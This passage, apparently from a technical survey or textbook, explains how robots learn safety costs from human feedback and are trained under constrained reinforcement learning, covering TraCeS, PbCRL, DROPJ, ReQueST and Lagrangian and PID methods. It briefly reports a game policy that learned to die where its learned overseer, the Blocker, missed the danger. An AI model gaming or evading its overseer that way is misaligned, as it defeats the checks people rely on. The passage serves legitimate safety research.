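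TraCeS spreads that single judgement over the steps of the run. A network reads the steps in order and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. Suppose a four-step run has the factors 1, 0.98, 0.2 and 1. The product is 0.196, so the network predicts a rejection, and most of the drop comes from the third step. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so the four costs are 0, 0.02, 1.61 and 0.

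Because no factor exceeds 1, a run can never become more acceptable as it goes on. This suits harm that can't be undone, such as a broken glass. It also lets evaluators label a run partway through. If a run was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the problem began between those steps.

The developer then chooses how often runs must be acceptable. For a rate of 90%, the average total cost may be at most $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. This limit is stricter than necessary. If nine runs in ten are certain to be acceptable and the tenth has a 5% chance of being acceptable, the average chance is 90.5%, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.30, which exceeds the limit. For safety, it is better for the limit to be too strict than too loose. The calculation still depends on the network's predictions being right. The researchers used 90% in their main experiments. A kitchen robot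 would need a much higher rate, since 90% allows one unacceptable run in ten.

TraCeS kept the average cost below a hidden limit of 25 in all eight simulated tasks in the main results, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task. A simpler network that also had to learn both the cost and the limit exceeded 25 in five of the tasks. RLSF, which was given the limit, exceeded it in one but earned less reward than TraCeS in six. The costs that TraCeS learned also tended to peak around when the true total crossed the limit, so it had assigned high costs to roughly the right steps.

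The simulator produced these labels too, but Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a person labelled whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled runs per training run, TraCeS produced acceptable runs more often than RLSF or the simpler network. A fall is about the easiest hazard to see on video, so the test gives little evidence about subtler ones.

### Learning a limit from corrections

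A person standing next to the robot can also correct it during a run, which shows where the limit lies without any labelling afterwards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, built a method around this for robots that use *model predictive control*, or MPC. Such a robot uses a mathematical model of its own motion to plan a short movement, carries out the first action, and then plans again. The plan has to satisfy a safety constraint

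$$\phi_0 + \theta_1\phi_1 + \dots + \theta_r\phi_r \le 0,$$

where each $\phi$ is a feature of the movement that the developer chose, such as a distance or a speed, and the weights $\theta$ are unknown. The robot has to learn the weights from the person's corrections.

The robot uses only the direction of each correction, because people often push too hard or too softly but usually push towards safety. Each correction rules out some of the possible weights, and the robot continues with a constraint that fits the remaining ones. If the only unknown were how far the arm should stay from the glass, a push away from the glass when the arm was eight centimetres from it would rule out every margin of eight centimetres or less.

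Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of corrections. Unlike RLSF and TraCeS, their method also reports when no set of weights fits the corrections, instead of returning a bad constraint. This would alert a developer who forgot to include a feature for the elbow.

The researchers tested the method with people in two simulated games and on a real robot arm that poured water while moving. The arm learned its constraint from a few dozen corrections. This is stronger evidence about human judgement than most work in this area provides, because the labels usually come from simulators. But the method needs a model of the robot's motion and a list of relevant features, and a VLA that turns camera images directly into actions has neither. A user can press an emergency stop if the robot still leaves the safe region, but the method relies on people correcting the robot before something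 goes wrong, such as a glass falling.

### Rankings do not fix the size of a cost

A trained policy can be unsafe even if the cost model correctly predicts all of a developer's comparisons and safe/unsafe labels for whole runs. This is because a limit applies to the average cost, and neither kind of judgement measures how large a cost is.

Take a limit of 5 and a policy with four equally likely runs:

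| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | 25 |
| Learned cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.25 |

The learned costs rank the runs correctly and put the first three below 5 and the fourth above it, so they are consistent with every comparison and label. But the learned costs average 2.25, so the policy passes even though its true average cost is five times the limit.

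More training would hardly help. The learned average would reach 5 only if run 4 had a cost of 17, and the run's "unsafe" label pushes its cost up less and less as the cost rises. The push has a strength of $1 - \sigma(6-5)$, or 0.27, at a cost of 6, but only about 0.000006 at 17, because the predicted probability that the run is unsafe is already almost 1.

Li and colleagues argue that this problem is common because the true costs of robot runs are *heavy-tailed*, which means that a few runs are far worse than the rest. One accident tends to lead to others, since a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position for the next few seconds. When the researchers plotted the costs of 5,000 simulated runs, the true costs had a long right tail. The costs from a standard Bradley–Terry model were roughly symmetric, and their average fell below the limit when the true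 average was above it.

Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning or PbCRL, changes what the cost model has to achieve on unsafe runs. It measures learned costs from the limit, so that 0 is exactly on it. The standard loss for an unsafe run is $-\ln\sigma(\hat C)$, and PbCRL replaces this with

$$-\ln \sigma(\hat C - \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is a positive number. The range from 0 to $\delta$ is a *dead zone*, where an unsafe run is above the limit but not far enough above it. In the example, run 4 has a learned cost of 1 on this scale. With $\delta = 1$, its loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69 and the upward push from 0.27 to 0.5.

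Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost at every stage of training, and they conclude that the learned costs have a heavier tail. But in the proof they treat each run's cost as a separate number, and under that assumption a dead zone of 1 adds less than 1 to each unsafe run's cost. The cost of run 4 would rise from 6 to just under 7, the average would be about 2.5, and the unsafe policy would still pass.

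The effect is larger in practice, probably because the cost model scores each step and adds up the scores. If training raises the score of a collision, the total for a run with 97 collisions rises 97 times as much as the total for a run with one.

PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ while the policy trains, to bring the share of runs that the cost model classifies as unsafe closer to the share that evaluators label unsafe. This can correct a model that puts the boundary in the wrong place, but it cannot detect the error in the example, where both shares are one in four.

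Another term in the loss rewards the cost model for giving different runs different costs, since costs that barely differ give the policy little to learn from. On the goal task, the policy's average cost halfway through training was 18.4 with this term and 24.8 without it. The final cost was about the same either way, but the final reward rose from 20.7 to 23.4 with the term. Making the term's weight ten times larger ruined the policy.

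### What the dead zone achieved

The researchers trained policies on six simulated robot tasks. In three of them, robots run without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three, a wheeled robot moves around obstacles to reach a goal, push a box or press a button. The table gives the average true cost of the trained policies, with the cost limit in brackets. "Standard" is a cost model without the dead zone.

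| Task (limit) | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Walker2d (5) | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 20.7 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 36.2 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 4.3 |

PbCRL stayed within the limit on every task, and the standard model exceeded it on five of the six. The extra safety reduced reward by about 4% on the goal task (23.4 against 24.3) and 22% on the pushing task (3.2 against 4.1). On two simulated driving tasks with a limit of 0.1, PbCRL had average costs of 0.07 and 0.08, and the standard model again exceeded the limit.

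RLSF was safe here but performed poorly on the goal task, with a reward of 5.8. Chirra and colleagues had achieved 24.7 on a similar task using labels on single steps. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to longer segments. This explanation fits the way RLSF penalises harmless steps that appear in unsafe runs.

The two Bradley–Terry cost models were about equally good at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. On the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate (82% against 80%), but the policy trained with it had an average cost of 50.8, so a developer who tested only the cost models' accuracy would have chosen the wrong one.

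A program with access to the true cost supplied all the judgements in the robot and driving tasks. Each robot task used 20,000 queries, which would take a person about 167 hours at half a minute each. The researchers collected 18,000 of them before training the policy and the other 2,000 during training. Without the later queries, the average cost was 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the pushing task, both over the limit. The runs used for the early queries came from a policy trained on the true cost, which a developer who didn't know that cost would not have.

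The results also depend on $\delta$. The average cost on the goal task was 28.1 without a dead zone, 27.5 with $\delta = 0.1$, 18.5 with $\delta = 1$ and 16.5 with $\delta = 2$. Li and colleagues could see that 1 was a good starting value because they knew the true costs. A developer who doesn't know the true costs could at least start with a large value and reduce it if the robot is too cautious.

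Human judgements would also contain mistakes. The researchers flipped some of the labels and measured how far the learned costs were from the true ones, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions match. On the goal task, PbCRL's distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5 with 5% errors and 36.8 with 10%. The standard model's distance was 42.7 with clean labels, so 10% errors removed most of PbCRL's advantage. Real error rates may well be in this range. The annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues agreed on about 86% of pairs, as we would expect if each were wrong about 8% of the time. On a driving task, the dead zone made almost no difference to the distance even with clean labels. The researchers did not report how safe the policies were when the labels contained errors.

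A more basic difficulty is that 97 collisions are 97 times as bad as one in these simulations because the simulator counts them that way. No evaluator made that judgement, and a person might think that the first collision did most of the harm. Comparisons and labels cannot determine how much worse 97 collisions are than one, and $\delta$ only pushes the costs in a plausible direction.

A developer can avoid the question by limiting how often runs are unsafe, as TraCeS does, instead of how large their total cost is. Safe/unsafe labels measure this directly. In the four-run example, a quarter of the runs are unsafe, so the policy would fail any sensible limit. But a chipped beaker then counts as much as a kitchen full of broken glass. A reasonable compromise would be to set a few separate limits, such as one for minor damage, a much lower one for serious damage, and an even lower one for injury.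 People would decide which harms belong in which class, and the labels would only have to record which class occurred.

### Different goals, shared safety rules

A developer may have no separate safety labels, only a large set of ordinary comparisons from many people who wanted different things from the robot. One person wanted speed and another wanted the cup placed neatly, but none wanted broken glass. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown ask whether a developer can extract the shared safety rules from such comparisons and use them for a new task whose reward ignores safety.

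They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared part, which subtracts a penalty $K$ for every unsafe step. In their first theorem, they prove that with unlimited data and a large enough $K$, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will score every safe run above every unsafe one. $K$ must exceed any difference that personal goals could make over a whole run, so that nobody would accept even one unsafe step in exchange for a better result.

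This condition is demanding. In one task, clips have 16 steps and each step earns at most 1, so the theorem requires a penalty above 32. The experiments used a penalty of 10 because larger ones made it harder for the simulated robots to explore. The method can evidently work when the theorem's conditions aren't met, but then the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

The second theorem shows that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the reward model ranks all runs exactly as that group does. A model trained on pooled comparisons ranks a run by how often it beats the other runs, averaged over everybody's answers, so a big group can outvote the rest on every pair that people disagree about. The share that guarantees this is between one half and nearly all of the data. It is lower when the group has strong views, meaning it places many other runs between the two in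 such a pair. With 100 possible runs and at least 50 of them in between, a share of 66% is enough.

To demonstrate this, Lin and Brown had one group supply ten times as many comparisons as any other. In one task, a simulated robot runs between two walls it must not cross. The large group preferred it to stand still, and the small group preferred it to run fast. The reward model scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also gave needlessly high scores to runs the large group preferred. A developer who added this reward to a new task would get a robot that avoids the walls but tends to stand still.

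Their alternative is to combine movements instead of rewards. A network infers each person's goal from a set of their comparisons, without anyone naming it. The researchers then train a policy that can act on any of these goals, and each goal gives it a different *skill*. Since everybody disliked unsafe steps, every skill should avoid them. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step and is trained only to maximise the task reward. It cannot command the motors directly, so it can only produce movements that the skills allow. For example, if the crowd's goals were the four corners of a room, the robot can reach the middle by switching between the skills for the corners.

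The table gives averages over six simulated tasks with balanced data. A reward of 1 equals the reward of a method that had the true safety signal, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of a policy that ignored safety.

| Method | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus crowd reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |
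| Task reward plus reward from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |

Combining skills did better on both measures than adding the crowd's reward, and was less sensitive to the makeup of the crowd. When one group supplied ten times as much data, the skill methods' reward fell and their cost rose by at most 0.02 each. When the rewards were added instead, reward fell by 0.14 and cost rose by 0.10, averaged over different weights.

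The method in the last row of the table, which follows *Safe RLHF* and uses comparisons that concern only safety, performed best. So a developer who is still planning what to ask evaluators should ask about safety separately, and use the skill method only for old data that mixes safety judgements with others.

All the comparisons came from known reward functions, and Lin and Brown say it remains an open question whether real people's judgements share a safety rule in this way. They also tested the method with randomly flipped answers. The policies became less safe but their task reward hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the task reward would not notice the loss of safety.

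Combining skills also works only for things the robot must never do. Suppose the limit is one light touch of the glass per run. One skill touches the glass at the first step and another at the second, so each is within the limit. A policy that switches from the first skill to the second after one step touches the glass twice. Using each skill for longer reduces this problem but makes the robot less able to handle new tasks.

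People also differ in how much risk they accept. Lin and Brown point out that the only limit everyone then agrees on is the most tolerant person's. If one evaluator would let the arm pass two centimetres from a full wine glass and everyone else wants ten, the shared limit is two centimetres. The developer should choose the distance deliberately, perhaps using what the most cautious people in the kitchen would accept.

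## Getting unsafe examples without causing harm

A cost model needs examples of unsafe behaviour. If a robot arm knocks over and breaks a glass in one run out of a hundred, collecting 500 unsafe examples would take about 50,000 runs and break 500 glasses. Developers can avoid most of this breakage by having a person block dangerous actions, using a simulator, staging harmless accidents, or training a network to generate synthetic examples of accidents from past runs.

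### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried blocking on three Atari games. Two of the researchers watched every step. When the policy proposed a catastrophic action, they replaced it with a safe one and the policy received a penalty. The system recorded which actions they blocked, and after 4.5 hours it used these labels to train a *Blocker*, a network that took over the blocking for the rest of training. The Blocker is in effect a cost model for single steps, and its unsafe examples are actions that the policy never carried out.

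In Pong, the policy had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. Blocking prevented every catastrophe in both games, while policies without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. In Road Runner, where dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but never reached zero. An early Blocker failed because the policy could score more by dying and repeating the easy first level. After 16 million frames, the policy learned to die in a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't detect the danger.

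The human time required is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps per unsafe example and the number of unsafe examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per step × 166 steps per example × 120 examples, or about four hours. Each example took only 166 steps because the untrained policy attempted catastrophes so often. After training, it attempted one about every 100,000 steps, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A VLA starts from competent demonstrations, so its unsafe attempts may be rare from the beginning.

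Blocking also works only if the overseer has enough time to react and the accident can still be prevented at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down for the overseers. But slowing a robot arm can change the outcome, because a glass that slides when nudged gently may tip over when the arm moves at full speed.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) describes a system that gives the person more warning and learns more from each takeover. It shows where the policy is heading, and the person takes over if the path looks dangerous. The system then predicts the states that the policy's action would have led to and records, for each one, that the person's action was better. One takeover near the glass therefore yields several comparisons about positions the arm never reached. Comparisons for later positions are less reliable, because a correction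 that suits the arm's current position may not suit its position a second later.

The person still has to watch the whole time. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second learned system to time the takeovers and keeps the person as a backup.

### Simulators and staged accidents

In simulation, a robot can break any number of glasses, and the simulator can label each accident automatically. Most of the cost models described so far learned from simulated runs, and Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA in generated scenes. But simulators are hard to build. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, developers need a digital version of every object, soft objects and people are difficult to simulate accurately, and matching the simulated images to a real camera's can take months.

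Staging accidents on a real robot gives real physics without a simulator. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, steered a robot arm by remote control to collect 350 successful attempts at throwing a tomato into a bin and 150 failures. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, suggest dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. A model can learn from plastic cups which movements lead to a fall, but not how hard a gripper can squeeze a wine glass before it cracks. Staging also misses accidents that nobody has thought of.

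### Asking about imagined behaviour

A *world model* is a network that predicts the robot's next observation from its past observations and its next action. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a whole imagined run, so a world model can serve as a simulator that nobody had to build by hand.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that uses a world model to invent runs for evaluators to label. It searches for the run $\tau$ that maximises

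$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label would be, $p$ is the run's probability under the world model, and $\lambda$ controls how realistic the run has to be. The researchers used four versions of $J$, which favour runs that

- make several reward models disagree,
- differ from the runs already labelled,
- have a high predicted reward, or
- have a low predicted reward.

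Searching for movements with high predicted reward can expose a reward model's mistakes before a policy exploits them. In the feeding task described earlier, this search might have shown evaluators a spoon behind somebody's head. Searching for movements with low predicted reward deliberately looks for unsafe behaviour.

In a simple navigation task, real training runs rarely came near a trap. ReQueST still learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the resulting policy never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only on real runs never learned about the trap, and their policies failed 75% of the time. But this test favoured ReQueST, because the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0, which let the search place the robot anywhere on the map. In a driving game with camera-like images, the most realistic setting worked best. A program supplied all the labels, and the world models learned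 from random behaviour, which could itself be unsafe.

Rahtz and colleagues had twenty contractors spend a total of 160 hours exploring a 3D game world while trying not to fall off the edge. Contractors then spent 10 hours scoring imagined clips by drawing a curve that rose near apples and dropped sharply near the edge. The resulting ReQueST policy ate two of the three apples on average. Standard reinforcement learning ate all three, but only after more than 900 falls. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them due to contractors' mistakes.

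The researchers then removed every run with an unsafe event and repeated the process, and the final policy was about as safe as before. The world model no longer had any examples of falls, but contractors could still give low ratings to views from near the edge. This approach only works if danger is visible in advance. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which looks safe until the gripper opens.

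The imagined clips were often poor. Apples flickered in and out of view, and some scenes turned into a jumble of colours. In a version where the policy had to avoid red blocks, the world model tended to add blocks in arbitrary places if none were visible in the first frame. Contractors had instructions to give a neutral score if they couldn't tell what was happening. Skipping such clips would be safer, because a neutral score trains the reward model to treat confusing scenes as harmless.

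### DROPJ

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, replace ReQueST's automatic search with a person who goes looking for trouble. They tested their method, DROPJ, on a racing game viewed from above, where driving on the grass or the kerb counts as unsafe. It has four steps:

1. A world model learns from 600 recorded drives. The researchers drove mostly safely but sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose.
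2. A person drives inside the world model using the arrow keys, for ten runs of about 30 seconds each. They explore freely and deliberately visit unsafe states.
3. The system cuts these imagined runs into clips of 20 steps and shows them in pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. A reward model learns from the answers.
4. In the actual game, the car uses model predictive control. It imagines 15 short sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first four actions, and plans again.

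Having a person drive saves a lot of computing. ReQueST took more than three minutes to produce each clip, or about four hours for 75, while the ten human drives took five minutes in total and covered a wider variety of situations. When the researchers replaced only ReQueST's generated clips with human drives, the car scored higher, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). It drove on the grass about as often.

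Kazantzidis and colleagues describe the training as completely safe, but this is true only of the steps inside the world model, because the drives recorded in the first step already contained unsafe behaviour. For a physical robot, they suggest using records of past failures or staged accidents, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. DROPJ therefore requires fewer real accidents, but it still requires some.

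### What a safety reason does to the reward

The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry loss described earlier, but the weights now depend on the person's reason for preferring a clip. Clip 1 gets a label $\mu$ and clip 2 gets $1-\mu$. The loss is smallest when $P(1 \succ 2) = \mu$, so each label sets a target for the difference between the clips' total rewards, $R_1 - R_2 = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$.

| Answer | Label | Difference it aims for |
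|---|---|---|
| Only clip 1 is safe | 1 | As large as possible |
| Both safe, clip 1 is better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Both safe and equally good, or both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both safe, clip 2 is better | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| Only clip 2 is safe | 0 | As far below zero as possible |

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety over other goals. Their proof compares how strongly the labels pull on the reward model's prediction when it is unsure, at a predicted probability of 0.5. There, a safety label pulls with a strength of 0.5 and an ordinary label with 0.25. At 0.9, however, the safety label pulls with only 0.1, while the ordinary label pulls the prediction back down with 0.15. The labels' more lasting effect is that safety can change the reward more than speed can.

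But later gains can still outweigh a larger difference in score. Suppose training stops when a clip in which the arm touches the glass scores 5 points less than a safe one. If touching the glass lets the arm score 1.1 points more in each of five later clips, it gains 5.5 points and ends up with a higher total. DROPJ plans only 15 steps ahead, so such gains have little time to add up, but a robot that plans further ahead could run into this problem. The labels do not set a safety limit, because nothing in the method measures expected harm.

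The label for two unsafe clips also pushes their rewards together, even if the arm brushes the glass in one clip and smashes it in the other. A version with several safety reasons lets people choose between unsafe clips, so developers should prefer it when some harms are much worse than others.

### Results with real users

One person gave almost all the feedback, and a second repeated part of it. The 500 comparisons used for the main DROPJ model took about 66 minutes, while 500 without safety reasons took about an hour. The researchers tested each trained model on ten drives.

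The car drove on the grass significantly less when the feedback included safety reasons than with ordinary comparisons, whether or not those allowed ties (p = 0.02 and p = 0.004). It also slowed down for turns and covered less of the track, though the drop in coverage was significant only against the version that allowed ties (p = 0.006). A model trained on the second person's answers never touched the grass and scored about as well as the first person's model. A model trained by reinforcement learning in the game itself scored higher, but drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps during training.

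The two people disagreed about safety in only 2% of the pairs that both answered and that included at least one unsafe clip. But 35% of all 600 pairs were skipped by at least one of them, often because the world model had produced something impossible or because the car was close to the edge of the road. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of how they would judge borderline cases, which matter most for deciding where to set a safety limit.

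The researchers also corrupted some of the answers. Safety held up well when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but fell sharply when more than 15% of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong. Evaluators who can't see the robot's elbow could easily make that many mistakes.

A harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, used 1,500 comparisons. People named the most serious hazard in each pair, and each hazard had its own weight. The table shows how the results changed when the researchers lowered some weights from 1 to 0.98.

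| Lowered weight | Grass | Potholes | Other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes and cars | Almost none | More contact | More contact |
| Grass | More contact | Very little contact | No contact |
| Cars | Very little contact | Slightly more contact | More contact |

Such a small change can matter because training with a label of 0.98 pushes the difference toward only 3.9, while training with a label of 1 pushes it up without limit. The hazards also affected one another, since collisions with other cars pushed the car into potholes.

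This version is also evidence that the theorem does not hold in general. When the researchers lowered the weight for ordinary preferences to 0.75 and kept every safety weight at 1, the car hit fewer cars but drove over more grass and potholes. They explain that people had also used ordinary preferences to mark down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle but had not yet hit it, so lowering that weight removed useful warnings.

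All of these results come from driving games with three controls: steering, acceleration and braking. For a robot arm with 14 controls, trying 15 sequences of actions would cover a much smaller share of the options. A developer could still use the imagined clips to train a cost model for a VLA.

### Where world models go wrong

A world model is least reliable where it has little data, and careful robots produce little data about accidents. If the training data doesn't include an elbow hitting a glass, the world model may predict that the elbow passes through it. The evaluator then labels the clip safe, and the cost model learns that the movement is harmless. DROPJ also uses the world model for planning, so the same error can affect the actions the car takes.

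Kazantzidis and colleagues found that DROPJ still drove well when its world model had learned from only 25 drives and could barely recreate a turn, but it failed with ten drives. The result with 25 is encouraging, but it may not hold where hazards are rarer. Grass, the hazard in this game, borders the road almost everywhere, so even a few drives contain many views of it, whereas 25 runs in a kitchen might not include any broken glass.

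Cao and Bansal show that a world model can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty. They trained one on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The world model underestimated how far the car would travel, and two existing safety filters, which replace actions that seem likely to end in failure, let it hit an obstacle. One of them, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a situation as unsafe when several predictions disagree, but here the predictions agreed and were all wrong.

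Adding more accidents to the data does not fully solve the problem. In another of their simulations, much like the cup task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 runs, 1,286 of them failures, but a standard filter still intervened only after the vase had tipped too far to save.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious when the two differ. This prevented many failures in simulation and on the real arm with the tomato. A developer cannot use this check directly to decide which training clips to trust, because an imagined accident has no real observation to compare it with. But a developer can start the world model a second before a recorded or staged accident and see whether it predicts what happened. If it gets the outcome wrong, people should safely stage more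 accidents of that kind before anyone labels the model's clips of them.

Larger video models may also help, because they learn from far more footage than any robot can record. The Gemini Robotics team fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 on robot data and edited hazards into pictures of real scenes. The model's videos showed policies behaving in potentially unsafe ways, and the team reproduced some of this behaviour on real robots. The team also checked the model's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, some with unfamiliar objects or backgrounds. On ordinary tasks, the model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. The team used the videos only to test policies, but evaluators could label similar videos to train a cost model.

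## Training a policy to stay within a limit

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so a developer with a reward, a cost and a safety limit needs a training method that uses all three. Constrained reinforcement learning does this, but it takes the cost as given, so errors in a learned cost carry over to the policy.

### The constrained problem

Researchers usually state the problem as a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. To the states, actions, reward and cost described earlier, it adds where runs start and how likely each next state is after each action. It can also have several costs, each with its own limit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. With $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and cost, and $b$ for the limit, the aim described earlier becomes

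$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b.$$

The best policy often uses up the whole limit. Suppose the quick route to the shelf gives a reward of 6 but leads the policy to topple the glass in 5% of runs, while the careful route gives a reward of 5 and never touches the glass. If the limit allows the glass to topple in 1% of runs, the best policy takes the quick route in one run out of five. It then topples the glass in $0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01$ of runs, and its average reward is 5.2. A developer should therefore set the limit at a level of harm they would accept.

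Many researchers also discount the cost, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Late accidents then add little to the total. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 steps a second, a glass that falls ten seconds into a run adds only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, so a policy could topple a glass at that point in every run and stay within the limit of 0.01. Limiting the undiscounted total is safer, and *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) does this in its experiments.

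### Putting a price on cost

The *Lagrangian method* turns the constrained problem back into an ordinary one by charging the policy for cost. The policy maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, where the price $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average cost and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - b)\big),$$

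where $\eta$ is a step size. With a limit of 2, a step size of 0.1 and a starting price of 0, three rounds might look like this:

| Round | Average cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1.4 |

After the second round, one unit of cost cancels out 1.5 units of reward, so the policy shifts toward safer movements. In the third round, the cost is below the limit, and the weight on cost starts to fall.

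Training with a limit avoids having to guess the right size for a fixed penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot incurred huge costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

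The method needs little extra code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian, a common version that adds an adjustable penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier, to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. Zhang and colleagues train SafeVLA with a Lagrangian method, using costs coded in the simulator.

However, the policy can break the limit many times before the penalty weight settles. Stooke and colleagues note that the usual proofs of convergence require the weight to change more slowly than the policy, so the penalty may take a long time to build up. On a physical robot, each violation could mean broken glass. Starting with a high weight helps. When Achiam and colleagues started at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the policies stayed within the limit, but they earned much less reward. A high starting weight may also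 have fallen by the time the policy needs it. Their four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and then its violations rose too sharply for the weight to keep up.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the method's results depend heavily on the value of the multiplier.

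### Stopping the price from swinging

Stooke and colleagues explain why the cost often swings above and below the limit during training. The multiplier adds up all past violations, which engineers call *integral control*. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost gets back down to the limit. The policy no longer needs such a strong penalty at that point, so it becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls until the cost climbs past the limit again, and the cycle repeats.

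Their remedy is a *PID controller*, a standard tool in engineering that adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running sum of those differences, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last round, or 0 if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the plain method.

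With $K_P = K_I = 0.1$ and $K_D = 0$, the costs of 12, 7 and 1 from the table give multipliers of 2.0, 2.0 and 1.3. The multiplier is higher while the violation is large and drops faster once the cost is below the limit. The derivative term can raise the multiplier before the cost exceeds the limit. If the cost next rose from 1 to 1.8, it would still be within the limit, but with $K_D = 0.1$ this term would add 0.08 to the multiplier.

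Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals past hazards. The plain method caused swings or slow overshoot in most environments. The proportional term removed most of both while keeping rewards high, and the derivative term prevented overshoot in one of the hardest tasks. A larger step size also stopped the swings in the plain method, but the penalty weight then jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward.

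Other results for PID control are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control on a task with several limits at once and found it relatively stable only within a narrow range of settings. This is a drawback for a developer who wants separate limits for minor damage, serious damage and injury. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller that includes the plain and PID rules as special cases. This controller reduced the swings further, but only in simulation.

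### Constrained policy optimisation

Lagrangian training reacts to violations after they occur. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every new policy within the limit. Each update has five steps:

1. The current policy controls the robot for a batch of runs. From these runs, the algorithm estimates the average cost, and how reward and cost would change if it slightly changed the policy's parameters.
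2. It sets a *trust region*, which contains only policies that choose nearly the same actions as the current one. The estimates are unreliable for policies that behave very differently.
3. Within this region, it treats reward and cost as if they changed in straight lines. It picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit.
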